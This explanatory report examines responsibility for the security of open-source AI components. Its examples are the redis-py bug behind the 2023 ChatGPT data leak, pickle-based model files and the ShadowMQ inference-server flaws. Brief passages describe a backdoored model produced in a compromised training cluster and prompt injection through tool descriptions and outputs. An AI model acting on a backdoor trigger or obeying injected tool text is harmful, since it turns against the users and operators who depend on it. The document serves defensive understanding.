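# Who is responsible for the security of open-source components and plugins in AI systems

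## What AI systems are built from and who stands behind the parts

Open-source software is code that its authors publish for anyone to read, change and reuse, usually free of charge. Meyers and Gibert (2024) write in *Questioning the Conventional Wisdom on Liability and Open Source Software* that it makes up more than 80 percent of most modern applications. AI systems follow the same pattern. A company that offers a chatbot writes a small part of the program itself and takes the rest from components, which are pieces of software that other people wrote. Many AI systems also connect to outside tools through plugins. If one of these parts has a security flaw, the harm can reach people who have never heard of its author. Responsibility includes both the ability to prevent that harm and the obligation to answer for it, and in open source these often fall to different people.

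### The parts of a chatbot

Suppose a software firm builds a customer-service chatbot and sells it to a retailer, which puts it on its website. The firm downloaded the chatbot's language model from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of training its own. The download is a file of weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's output. An inference server such as vLLM loads the weights and answers requests. A framework such as LangChain assembles the model's input text, and a search library such as FAISS finds passages in the retailer's manuals to add to it. Each of these programs is a dependency, a component the chatbot needs in order to run.

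The firm's engineers list the packages they need in a file, and a program called a package manager downloads them from a package registry, a public site such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Each package lists its own dependencies, so the package manager downloads those too, then their dependencies, until it has everything required. A package installed only because another dependency needs it is called a transitive dependency, and the engineers may never have seen its name. If their file permits newer versions, the next build of the chatbot can also include a new release without anyone deciding to update. A lockfile prevents this by fixing the exact version of every package.

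Each package has a maintainer, the person or team that accepts changes to the project and publishes its releases. Many projects publish through a release pipeline, a series of automated steps that build, sign and upload each new version. The signature proves that the holder of a secret key approved those exact bytes. Provenance adds a signed record of the source code and pipeline that produced the release. Two common schemes are in-toto, which records every build step in signed metadata, and SLSA, which sets graded levels of assurance. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that neither helps much if an intruder controls the pipeline, because the legitimate build system then gives the malicious package a valid signature. They count the early 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, an AI gateway library, as such a case.

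Two kinds of record help once something has gone wrong. A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, issued under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme. An SBOM, or software bill of materials, lists the components inside a product, with their versions and origins. If its SBOM is complete, the firm can search it when a new CVE appears for a library and find out within minutes whether the chatbot contains the affected version. SBOMs are often incomplete because firms usually ship such systems as container images, which are sealed bundles of a program and everything it needs to run. An image may combine several older images, with no single file listing their full contents.

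### How large the assembly is

Cesarano and Monperrus, of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, measured the whole assembly in April 2026. They began with the functions that an AI system needs, such as organising training runs, storing search indexes or cataloguing models, and used a language model to suggest open-source projects and references for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then checked that every function had at least one project and chose a released version of each to study. The final list had 48 projects.

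Those 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing these through all their own dependencies yields 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the transitive packages add another 309 million, or nearly four lines for every line in the projects people chose. The total is about 392 million. Of the 82.6 million lines, 51 million belong to general infrastructure such as container software, build systems and monitoring, which AI systems share with most other software.

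The 48 projects cover everything from data collection to monitoring, and a firm that downloads a finished model would use only some of them. The total also leaves out some code, because Cesarano and Monperrus did not trace transitive dependencies for projects in C and C++, and their method misses links that arise only when a program runs, such as those to graphics drivers. Some installed lines never run, so the total is best read as a measure of how much code an operator trusts, not of how much danger that code poses. No firm will read 392 million lines before it releases a chatbot, so whoever is responsible for the components has to rely on indirect signs of quality, such as signatures, provenance, CVE records and a maintainer's reputation.

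### Why a model file is harder to check than a program

Besides ordinary code, an AI system depends on models, datasets and specialised development platforms (*Securing the AI Supply Chain*, 2025). Hugging Face alone holds more than two million models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) likens the way models are distributed to the way software packages are. The firm in the example can compute the hash of its model file, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and compare it with the hash the publisher posted. If they match, the firm has the file the publisher released.

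An outsider can sometimes check an ordinary program for tampering by rebuilding it. This works if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and build environment always produce an identical file, bit for bit. Anyone can then compare the hashes of the two files, and a difference means that somebody tampered with the original build.

Two honest runs of the same training procedure on the same machines end with different weights. Computers round off the results of arithmetic, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c), and graphics processors carry out such sums in an order that varies from run to run. These differences compound over millions of training steps. A mismatch between the hashes of the two sets of weights therefore doesn't show that either run was tampered with.

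Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attack that exploits this gap. An intruder enters a legitimate developer's training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The file has the right hash, a valid signature and complete provenance. Retraining on clean machines would not expose the tampering, because retraining gives a different file even when the original model is untouched. Inspecting the weights does not reveal how the model will behave, and earlier research they cite found that a backdoored model can pass standard tests. Schemes such as SLSA and in-toto only shift trust from the file to whoever signed the record.

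Their most practical proposal is to split the work into steps. Data preparation and format conversion give the same output every time, so ordinary hashes can verify them. Only the training step needs a trusted party or device to confirm how it was done. Special hardware could do this, though not yet at the scale of the largest training runs. For now, a firm that downloads a model can verify which file it has, but must largely trust the developer's account of how it was made.

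### Honest flaws and malicious releases

A component can fail because its developers made a mistake or because somebody deliberately published harmful code. The standard example of a mistake is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free Java library that records what a program is doing. The volunteers who maintained Log4j accepted a feature from a community member in 2013, and in late 2021 people discovered that attackers could use the feature to take broad control of a machine. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, the flaw affected virtually every networked organisation, and one federal department alone spent 33,000 hours on its response.

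The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library in most Linux systems, was deliberate. According to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor called "Jia Tan" did useful work on the project for more than two years, while accounts that were probably fake pressed the unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. In February 2024 Jia Tan published a release with the backdoor, which allowed remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run commands on someone else's machine. Andres Freund, a developer, exposed it in March after noticing that remote logins were taking too much processor time. This was probably before anyone could use it, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

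When an accidental flaw comes to light, users should install the corrected version as fast as they can. But when the new version is itself the attack, the users who update slowest are the safest. A firm that pins its versions in a lockfile is therefore better protected against malicious releases but stays exposed longer to accidental flaws.

Technical checks do not cover both honest mistakes and deliberate attacks either. Checking a signature does not detect honest mistakes. In the XZ case, the attacker evidently held the signing key as well, as Liguori (2024) warned on the mailing list where the news broke. Comparing the release with the source code would have given a clue, because one piece of the backdoor existed only in the release archives, as Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. But most of the hostile code was in the public repository,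 disguised as test files.

### Add-ons that a model can call

An add-on is any plugin, tool server or skill that extends what an AI system can do, such as a tool that lets a retailer's chatbot look up orders. In a web browser or photo editor, a plugin runs when the user clicks a button or a programmer's code calls it, and the code sets the conditions for the call. In an AI system, the model's output triggers the call. The host, which is the application that runs the model and loads the add-ons, includes a description of each add-on in the model's input. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the model generates a structured request that names the order-lookup tool and the order number. The host passes the request to the tool and adds the answer to the model's input.

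No programmer decided in advance when that call would happen. The tool's description is plain prose, but changing its wording can change when the tool runs and which data it receives, much as editing program code can. This also allows prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it, such as in a tool's description or output, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions.

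OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* announced an early version in March 2023, with add-ons from a small group of invited companies. Each plugin's developer wrote one description for users and another for the model, so the two could describe the same tool differently. OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send fraudulent email or misuse the information they received. OpenAI has since retired these plugins.

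The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, extended the idea beyond a single product. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, from November 2024, presented it as an open standard that lets developers offer data or tools through an MCP server to any compatible AI application. The MCP specification calls tools "model-controlled" and recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. It does require applications to treat a tool's optional statements about its own behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so somebody must first decide which servers to trust. The list of tools may also change over time. When an add-on runs on its developer's own machines, the firm that connects to it cannot hash its files or lock its version.

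MCP has spread quickly. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement of July 2026 reported nearly half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits. Automated builds inflate download counts, which makes them a poor measure of the number of users. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a better idea of everyday use. It reports that the directory of its Claude assistant has more than 950 servers, which millions of people use every day.

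### What each party can see and change

Six kinds of party have some hold on the security of the chatbot. Each has a different view of it.

| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | The volunteer or team behind the search library | The source code, proposed changes, private reports of flaws; rarely who uses the library | The code, the releases, who else may publish |
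| Steward | A foundation that gives the project lasting support without selling it | How the project works and who runs it | Project rules, shared infrastructure, security help |
| Registry | The operators of PyPI, npm or Hugging Face | Uploads, publishers' accounts, download counts | Login rules for publishers, removal of a package or model |
| Integrator | The firm that sells the chatbot | Its own dependency lists, and the open code if it looks | Choice of components, versions and settings; when customers get updates |
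| Deployer | The retailer | What the chatbot does on its systems and which data it reaches | Permissions, connected add-ons, when to update or switch off |
| Public authority | A cybersecurity agency or a legislature | Reports from many organisations | Legal duties, purchasing conditions, public money |

When a security flaw was found in Log4j, the people who understood it best could not warn those exposed to it, because the project had no list of its users. Anyone could download the library and build it into other software. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that companies and their suppliers had to scramble to find out where they were using Log4j. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees the project, could publish a corrected version but could not install it on anyone's machine.

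Hosting sites can act faster, though bluntly. By the day after Freund's public warning about XZ, GitHub, which hosted the project's code, had disabled the repository. This cut off access to the malicious files but also broke the links in Freund's report. Patrakov (2024) then reposted the links from a mirror so others could keep examining the evidence.

### Who should answer when a part fails

Many maintainers hold that they owe their users nothing. Depierre (2022), in *I am not a supplier*, rejects the idea of a software supply chain. A car maker pays the companies that provide its seats and screws and has contracts with them, whereas a volunteer who puts code online has no relationship with the businesses that use it. Open-source licences provide the software "AS IS", "WITHOUT WARRANTY OF ANY KIND", and disclaim liability for damage from its use. Depierre would gladly take on a supplier's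 duties if paid like a supplier and working under a different licence.

American courts have mostly supported this position. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) explains that since the mid-1990s they have tended to let software licences determine liability, especially when the loss is purely financial. Choi thinks this goes too far and would treat donated code much as the law treats donated food. The common law does not excuse someone who gives away contaminated food just because it was a gift, and legislatures have since given donors only limited protection.

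The analogy is weaker in practice than in principle. By a count that Choi cites, about 7 million of 11.8 million open-source projects have a single maintainer, and the threat of a lawsuit might well drive these people away without making their code any safer. But a licence that excuses mistakes is a poor reason to excuse sabotage. Meyers and Gibert argue that people who knowingly distribute harmful code should perhaps face liability, and in 2024 they knew of no legal case against anyone linked to a malicious open-source package. A court would first have to find the person, who may be known only by a pseudonym, as "Jia Tan" is.

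Others would place the burden on the integrator, who chooses the code and profits from it. The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy, as quoted in Computing's *US announces far-reaching 5-point cybersecurity strategy*, assigned responsibility to the "stakeholders most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes" and expressly exempted open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products. LWN (2023) reported that James Bottomley, an open-source developer, proposed using indemnification contracts to the same end. One party would take over another's legal responsibilities, so that liability falls on those who make money from the code.

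Choi objects that companies cannot realistically inspect everything they use, and the KTH figures support this. A narrower duty seems more workable. Integrators can avoid components with known and exploited vulnerabilities, and Meyers and Gibert would also have them avoid components that no longer receive security updates. They doubt that liability would bring money to maintainers, because companies might instead write more of their own code or restrict their engineers to a list of approved packages. Both worked at Chainguard, which has a commercial interest in vetted open-source software, but their prediction is plausible because an approved list costs less than paying for thousands of projects.

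The argument for making deployers check what they run is based on the Log4j experience. The organisations that coped best knew where they used the library and had staff and procedures ready, so the review board recommended accurate inventories and documented response plans. It also found that few organisations could manage this. A retailer that buys a chatbot depends on the integrator for its SBOM and cannot check how the developer trained the model. But the retailer does control the chatbot's access, such as whether it can only read orders or also issue refunds.

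Finally, there is a case for public funding, because everyone benefits from a secure library but no single user has much reason to pay for it. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the volunteer community lacked the resources for secure coding practices and expert audits. It called on government and industry to fund central support, including a pilot scheme to maintain software that critical services rely on. Funding also has limits. The Log4j project already had clear roles for testing and approving new code, and the flaw still got through. Depierre (2026) complains in *The Hobbyist Maintainer Economic Gravity Well* that people who demand payment for hobbyist maintainers have not asked whether it would help them. A grant can pay for an audit or a second maintainer, but someone who writes software as a hobby may not want it to become a job.

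## ChatGPT's data leak of March 2023: a bug in an open-source database library

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and four days later blamed a bug in redis-py, an open-source library. This is the earliest widely known case of a reused library exposing the data of an AI service's users. The bug was in the library, but a change by OpenAI turned a rare fault into a leak. OpenAI had to answer to the regulator.

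### How one user's data reached another

Redis is a database that keeps its contents in memory, which makes it very fast to read. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, ChatGPT's servers kept copies of user information in Redis so they didn't have to query the main database for every request. The servers ran Python with Asyncio, a system that lets one program work on many requests at once, and connected to Redis through the redis-py library.

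redis-py keeps a shared pool of open connections because opening a new one for every request would waste time. For each request, the library takes a connection from the pool, sends the command, reads the reply and puts the connection back. The replies carry no label showing which command they answer, so the library relies on their order and expects the first reply to belong to the first command sent.

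Cancelling a request at the wrong moment breaks this order. Suppose a server requested Anna's account details but cancelled the request, perhaps because of a timeout, after sending the command and before reading the reply. redis-py still returned the connection to the pool, with Anna's details unread. When a request for Ben used that connection, the library sent Ben's command, read the first waiting reply and returned Anna's details.

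A GitHub user, drago-balto (2023), reproduced the fault with a short script in *Off by 1*. The script stored the values "foo" and "bar" under those same names, requested foo and cancelled the request. The next request, for bar, returned "foo". A routine connection test then failed, and a second request for foo returned "PONG", the answer to that test, because every reply was now one request behind.

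Most of these mix-ups in ChatGPT ended in a server error, because the leftover reply was not the type of data the request called for. Sometimes the type did match, and the server accepted another user's data as valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI changed its server in a way that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests. Each connection then had a small probability of returning the wrong data, which was enough to affect users on a service as busy as ChatGPT.

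### What leaked

Besides the chat titles, users may have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation if both were active at about the same time. OpenAI then found that the bug might also have exposed the payment information of 1.2 percent of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. that day. This included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

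The 1.2 percent are subscribers whose data might have been visible to a stranger. The stranger would have seen it only if a subscriber opened a confirmation email sent to the wrong person, or visited the "Manage my subscription" page during those nine hours. OpenAI therefore believed that very few people's details had reached someone else. It had confirmed no cases before 20 March but could not rule out isolated ones.

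### The public warnings

OpenAI later told the Italian data protection authority that the bug was previously unknown. OpenAI may not have known about it, but drago-balto had published the report, with the script and a suggested fix, on Friday 17 March, three days before the leak. The fix was to close the connection whenever a program cancels a request, so that nobody else can receive the unread reply.

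ikonst's *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection* (2022) had publicly described a closely related fault in December 2022, in the part of redis-py that does not use Asyncio. Earlier versions had closed a connection after any interruption. A contributor had removed that safeguard, arguing that a time-out does not always ruin a connection and that the code using the connection should decide what to do with it. Others objected that this code often can't tell that a reply is still waiting. The contributor accepted that the project should have caught the problem at the time and probably would have with better tests. By ikonst's count, it was the second time developers had reintroduced the fault.

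A company that relied on CVE records would not have learned of the flaw in time. Rapid7's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) reproduces the record, which dates from 26 March and was written in response to reports about ChatGPT. An SBOM would not have helped either, because on 20 March there was no CVE to check it against and no corrected version to install. Someone at OpenAI would have had to read the project's bug reports over the weekend and recognise the danger in one that did not mention leaked personal data.

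### The incomplete fix

OpenAI sent the Redis maintainers a patch as soon as it identified the bug. The maintainers merged their first fix, *AsyncIO Race Condition Fix* (2023), on 22 March. On 24 March, OpenAI announced that the bug was fixed, but drago-balto reported the same day that it still occurred in the new version, 4.5.3.

The fix covered only pipelines, which are batches of commands that a program sends together. Cancelling a single command could still leave a reply behind. In a second report, *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open, in unsafe state* (2023), drago-balto provided a more reliable test. It added a delay of a tenth of a second in each direction between the client and Redis, which made it easy to cancel a request before its reply arrived.

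OSV's *PYSEC-2023-46* (2023) explains that a second identifier, CVE-2023-28859, exists because the first fix was incomplete. The maintainers released version *4.5.4* on 29 March as a security update covering both CVEs. When drago-balto ran the test on this version, the library opened a new connection after the cancellation and every reply matched its request. Users who had promptly installed 4.5.3 had therefore remained exposed for several days while thinking they were safe.

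Rapid7 lists a severity score of only 3.7 out of 10 for the first CVE. Such a score describes the library in general and can't reflect what a particular company stores in its cache. A mixed-up reply is much more serious if it contains a customer's payment details than if it contains a page counter.

The fix also created work for people outside OpenAI. One project that never used Redis itself had to update because another of its packages depended on redis-py. Other users asked for the fix in older releases, and a maintainer asked drago-balto to help test one for Python 3.6, whose official support had ended in 2021. Another commenter wondered how much OpenAI was paying towards the library's maintenance. OpenAI had written that it could not have scaled ChatGPT without Redis and promised continued support and contributions, but it gave no figures.

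### Who could have caught it

The maintainers could have prevented the fault for everyone. A regression test, which recreates an old failure to check that it has not come back, would probably have stopped the safeguard's removal.

Some users of the library could also protect themselves. In the discussion that ikonst started, an engineer described encountering the related fault at the bicycle and scooter business of Lyft, a transport company. The fault took about a day to break a single server process, and colleagues often just shut the process down. The engineer later investigated, pinned the library to an older version and added a test to stop anyone from upgrading blindly. Lyft's engineers found the fault only after it had affected their own service, so their experience hardly shows that a careful integrator would find such a bug in advance.

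OpenAI could have prevented the leak without finding the bug, by checking that the data returned from Redis belonged to the user who requested it. It added this check afterwards. The check works whichever component causes the mix-up, and it is far easier than auditing every library. Developers normally assume that a database client returns the data they requested, so the need for the check is more obvious in hindsight. But it was a reasonable precaution for a cache that holds many customers' personal data, and it was entirely within OpenAI's control.

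OpenAI might also have noticed the problem sooner. Since most mix-ups caused server errors, the change at 1 a.m. should have left traces in its monitoring. The Italian authority found that a user reported the anomaly at 7:50 a.m., almost seven hours later. OpenAI improved its logging after the incident.

### What the Italian authority punished

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. OpenAI was the controller for ChatGPT. The Redis maintainers did not run the service or hold its users' data, and the Italian authority brought its case against OpenAI alone.

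News of the leak prompted Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation, which soon went far beyond the bug. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. In April it suspended the order on nine conditions, including better privacy information, age checks and a public information campaign. On 20 December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported.

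Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) attributes only €320,000 of the fine, about 2 percent, to the leak, for OpenAI's failure to report the breach to the Italian authority. Of the rest, €9 million was for failures over the legal basis for training, transparency and age checks, and €5.68 million was for not carrying out the information campaign as ordered.

The GDPR generally gives a controller 72 hours to report a breach to the competent authority. OpenAI met that deadline in Ireland, where it was about to set up a subsidiary. On 23 March it gave the Irish authority a country-by-country count of people who might be affected, including 440 in Italy, and assumed that the authority would pass this on. A company can usually deal with the authority of the member state where it has its main EU establishment as its lead regulator. But OpenAI had no establishment in the EU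 at the time, so the Garante held that it should have notified every national authority whose residents were affected.

This duty depends on the breach and the risk to people, whatever the cause, so it applied even though the bug was in an open-source library. The authority attributed the incident to a configuration problem in OpenAI's systems and errors in some lines of code. When it set the fine, it cited the open-source bug as one reason to rate the violation's seriousness as low. Other reasons included the small number of Italians affected, the ordinary nature of the data, OpenAI's quick repair of both its service and the library, and the report to Ireland. The bug's origin therefore helped reduce the penalty but did not shift responsibility to the library's maintainers.

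The authority did not decide whether OpenAI should have prevented the leak. Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate security, but the charges of January 2024 did not include it. The final order lists Article 32 and omits Article 33, which covers reporting breaches. This looks like a mistake, because the reasoning concerns only the failure to report. The decision also quotes the GDPR's general principle that controllers must protect data against unauthorised processing and accidental loss, and must be able to show that they comply. That principle makes no exception for third-party code, and newer European product law also holds makers responsible for the components they use in their products.

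### The annulment

OpenAI challenged the decision in court in Rome. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Italian authority had lost the legal power to impose the fine before it did so.

The Irish authority had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, almost nine months before the Italian decision. The court held that the pending case should have moved to Ireland at that point, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The Garante had sent only the continuing violations to Ireland, arguing that it could still punish those that were complete by then, including the missed report. The court found no legal basis for this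 distinction. It added that the distinction would require an authority to determine whether each violation was complete or continuing before anyone knew whether it had the power to decide the case.

The court did accept that the Garante had lawfully opened its formal proceedings in January 2024. It did not examine OpenAI's separate objection to the finding on the breach report, because it had already decided the case on the question of competence. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, cited in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, point out that the court never considered whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The €320,000 penalty, the only part of the fine that concerned the leak, was overturned along with the rest.

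## Model files and inference servers: unsafe code that spread by copying

The redis-py bug exposed data that a server already held, but a weakness in how AI programs read files and messages could let an attacker take over the whole machine. The programs used pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which can run code as a program reads it. Publishers of popular models now mostly use a safer format, but the same mistake kept appearing in inference servers, partly because projects had copied each other's code.

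### How a pickle file runs code

Deserialisation turns stored or transmitted bytes back into an object that a program can use. Suppose a Python program saves the date 5 December 2026. In JSON, a plain text format, it would store the characters "2026-12-05", and the program that reads them would need its own code to convert them into a date. Pickle instead stores an instruction to call Python's date function with that year, month and day. Loading the file executes the call and returns a date object.

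A pickle file can contain an instruction to call almost any function that Python can find. Loading a pickle that names the print function and the word "hello" displays "hello" on the screen, even if the program loading it contains no instruction to print. A function that deletes files or starts another program would run the same way, with all the permissions of the program that loads the file. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, therefore strongly discourages the use of pickle. Inspecting the loaded object gives no protection, because the function has already run.

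Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources. Developers used the format anyway because it saves any Python object without a description of its structure. Orca Security, a cloud security company, calls it the path of least resistance for fast-moving projects. PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training models, adopted pickle for its model files. Anyone who downloaded a PyTorch model to try it out therefore gave its publisher a chance to run code on their machine. According to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), researchers have found many malicious repositories on Hugging Face, including some that used pickle files for phishing.

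### Safer files and safer loading

Model weights don't need this flexibility because they are tables of numbers, which a program can rebuild from their names, shapes, number types and raw bytes. Hugging Face's safetensors format stores little more than a header describing each table, followed by the numbers. The format has no way to store a function call, so loading a file cannot trigger one. A safetensors file can still contain a model with a backdoor, but the backdoor affects only what the model does when it runs.

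Many older models existed only as pickle files, so PyTorch also offered a restricted loading mode, which programmers turned on by setting `weights_only=True`. In this mode, PyTorch allows only the functions on an approved list, mainly those needed to rebuild weights, and stops with an error if a file refers to any other. The project's documentation treated the mode as safe.

In April 2025, GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) published a researcher's report that a model file could run commands even when PyTorch loaded it with `weights_only=True`. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists 2.6.0 as the corrected version.

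The researcher noted that people used the restricted mode because they knew the ordinary one was unsafe. The flaw therefore affected users who had followed the official advice. An integrator could have accepted only safetensors files, but one that had to load older models had little reason to doubt PyTorch's documentation. Only the maintainers could repair the mode for everyone, and their fix was easy to track with an SBOM.

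Version 2.6 also made the restricted mode the default, so a programmer now has to switch it off to load an arbitrary pickle. Hugging Face's Transformers library saves models as safetensors by default. Pickle is still common, however. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle models in 929 of them (9.3 percent). Most are presumably harmless, but a user can't tell that from the file type.

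### What scanners miss

Hugging Face also scans uploaded files for dangerous content. In 2025 it was the only major model hub with built-in scanners, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). The pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and compares them with lists of permitted and forbidden patterns. *The Art of Hide and Seek* points out that such lists are never complete. An attacker can look for a dangerous function missing from the forbidden list, while a stricter list would block more legitimate models. Developers have already complained about scanners that flag harmless files.

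*DITTO* found another gap. Pickle has a registry of short codes that stand for functions, and existing scanners did not track changes to what a code stood for, so a harmless-looking code could lead to a dangerous function. The researchers built a scanner that tracks these changes and tested it on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. It caught all 92 in each of three runs. The result shows that developers can close this gap, but it is weak evidence about undiscovered attacks, because the researchers assembled the test themselves and included the attack they had just discovered.

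Formats other than pickle also need checking. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* identified vulnerabilities in Keras and Skops, two other tools for saving and loading models. Keras models can also contain a "Lambda" layer, which holds code chosen by the model's author. A hub is well placed to filter uploads because it receives every file before users do, but a file that passes a scan may still be unsafe to load.

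### ShadowMQ

Safetensors and PyTorch's restricted mode protect people who load model files. They did nothing about pickle inside the servers that run the models.

A large language model often needs several graphics processors. The inference server then runs as several processes, sometimes on different machines, that constantly exchange messages. Many servers do this with ZeroMQ, a fast messaging library, through its Python version, pyzmq. One pyzmq method, `recv_pyobj`, receives a message and immediately unpickles it. This is convenient between trusted processes on a closed network, but an outsider who can reach the socket, the point where the program receives messages, can run code on the server with a single message.

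Oligo Security noticed this pattern in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications with its Llama models. According to Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050*, the company reported the flaw on 29 September, and Meta released a corrected version on 10 October. Oligo then searched other projects and found nearly identical code that did not check who had sent a message. In November 2025, Oligo's *ShadowMQ* described all of these cases.

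Some projects clearly took the unsafe code from others. The vulnerable file in SGLang, an inference server, begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo reports no evidence of copying in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, whose developers may have chosen the same convenient method independently.

| Project | CVE | Response | Date of fix |
|---|---|---|---|
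| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON | 10 October 2024 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that messages come from a holder of a secret key | By 29 April 2025 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine as it was; the new default engine is unaffected | No fix for the old engine |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format | June 2025 |
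| SGLang | None for the flaw Oligo reported | Acknowledged the analysis and made partial fixes | Incomplete in November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft research project) | None | No patch | Still vulnerable in November 2025 |

Oligo counts vLLM among the projects that fixed the flaw, but NVD's *CVE-2025-30165*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the maintainers "decided not to fix this issue". They had already switched the old engine off by default, and fixing it would have required extensive changes. The flaw also affected only deployments that split a model across several machines in a particular way, and the maintainers advised anyone still running one to keep it on a secure network. The decision was reasonable, but it left projects that had copied the old engine's code without a patch they could use.

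The flaw in Max Server was also limited in scope because it applied only when an operator had switched on an experimental feature, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-60455*.

### Whose job it was to close the port

Companies disagreed about how serious these flaws were. Meta rated the one in Llama Stack 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk rated it 9.3. For TensorRT-LLM, Oligo cites a score of 9.3, but the listing for NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) gives 8.8. The official description, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025), assumes an attacker with local access to the server. Different assumptions about who can reach the socket probably explain much of the disagreement, and they also affect who should have prevented an attack.

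The pyzmq maintainer told Oligo that `recv_pyobj` was only for trusted sources and that running it on an open socket "isn't a choice pyzmq makes". The project still added a clear warning and rewrote its examples to use signed messages. The vLLM maintainers relied on deployers to secure their networks. Both positions are defensible, but deployers can protect a port only if they know it is open.

Igor Stepansky, a researcher at Orca, found that SGLang's optional image and video module started a message service that accepted connections from any network that could reach the machine. SGLang had a setting for restricting the address, but the code didn't apply it. A firewall would still have blocked outsiders, and the developers could have protected deployers without one by accepting only local connections by default.

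Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the public internet, some clearly belonging to inference servers in real use. It did not establish how many would unpickle messages from unknown senders, and it sells a product that detects such attacks, so the figure is better evidence of careless network settings than of exploitable servers. There is also little sign of actual attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the Llama Stack flaw in its October 2024 assessment, which appears in GCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024), and Orca had seen no exploitation of the SGLang flaws it reported when it published.

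### The same mistake in new code

On 5 November 2025, the same month Oligo published its report, SGLang's developers added the module that Stepansky later examined. Stepansky reported the flaw to the project and to CERT/CC on 4 February 2026, along with a similar one in another part of SGLang. The maintainers did not reply about either flaw. CERT/CC's Christopher Cullen then wrote a patch and submitted it on 3 March.

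The patch made the service accept only local connections by default, which would have ended remote attacks. It also switched messages to msgpack but fell back to pickle whenever msgpack could not read a message. An attacker could exploit that by sending a message in pickle format, so the format change alone would not have been enough. Cullen could offer the patch, but only the maintainers could put it into an official release. CERT/CC published the flaws on 12 March without a fix, and by 7 April its notice listed version 0.5.10 as the corrected release.

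In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported another unsafe use of pickle, again with no patch and no reply from the maintainers. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported yet another. By then the maintainers had begun moving to msgpack, but pickle was still the default. Orca had counted more than 20 places where the code loaded pickle data, and different people maintained different parts, so fixing one reported flaw left many other places to check.

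INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) reports that NVIDIA disclosed another deserialisation flaw in a different part of TensorRT-LLM in May 2026. In October, the security company JFrog disclosed the same combination of ZeroMQ and pickle in LMCache, which speeds up servers such as vLLM. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that LMCache listened only on the local machine by default. But the project's own example for Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, opened it to every network interface. Anyone who copied that example unchanged would have exposed the port. No fix was available on 7 October. By 16 October, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed only versions before 0.5.6 as affected.

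Copying therefore explains only part of the problem, such as the file that SGLang took from vLLM. Developers also kept writing the unsafe pattern into new code because pickle was convenient. Oligo adds that code-generation tools tend to reproduce common examples, whether or not they are safe.

### Why an SBOM misses a copy

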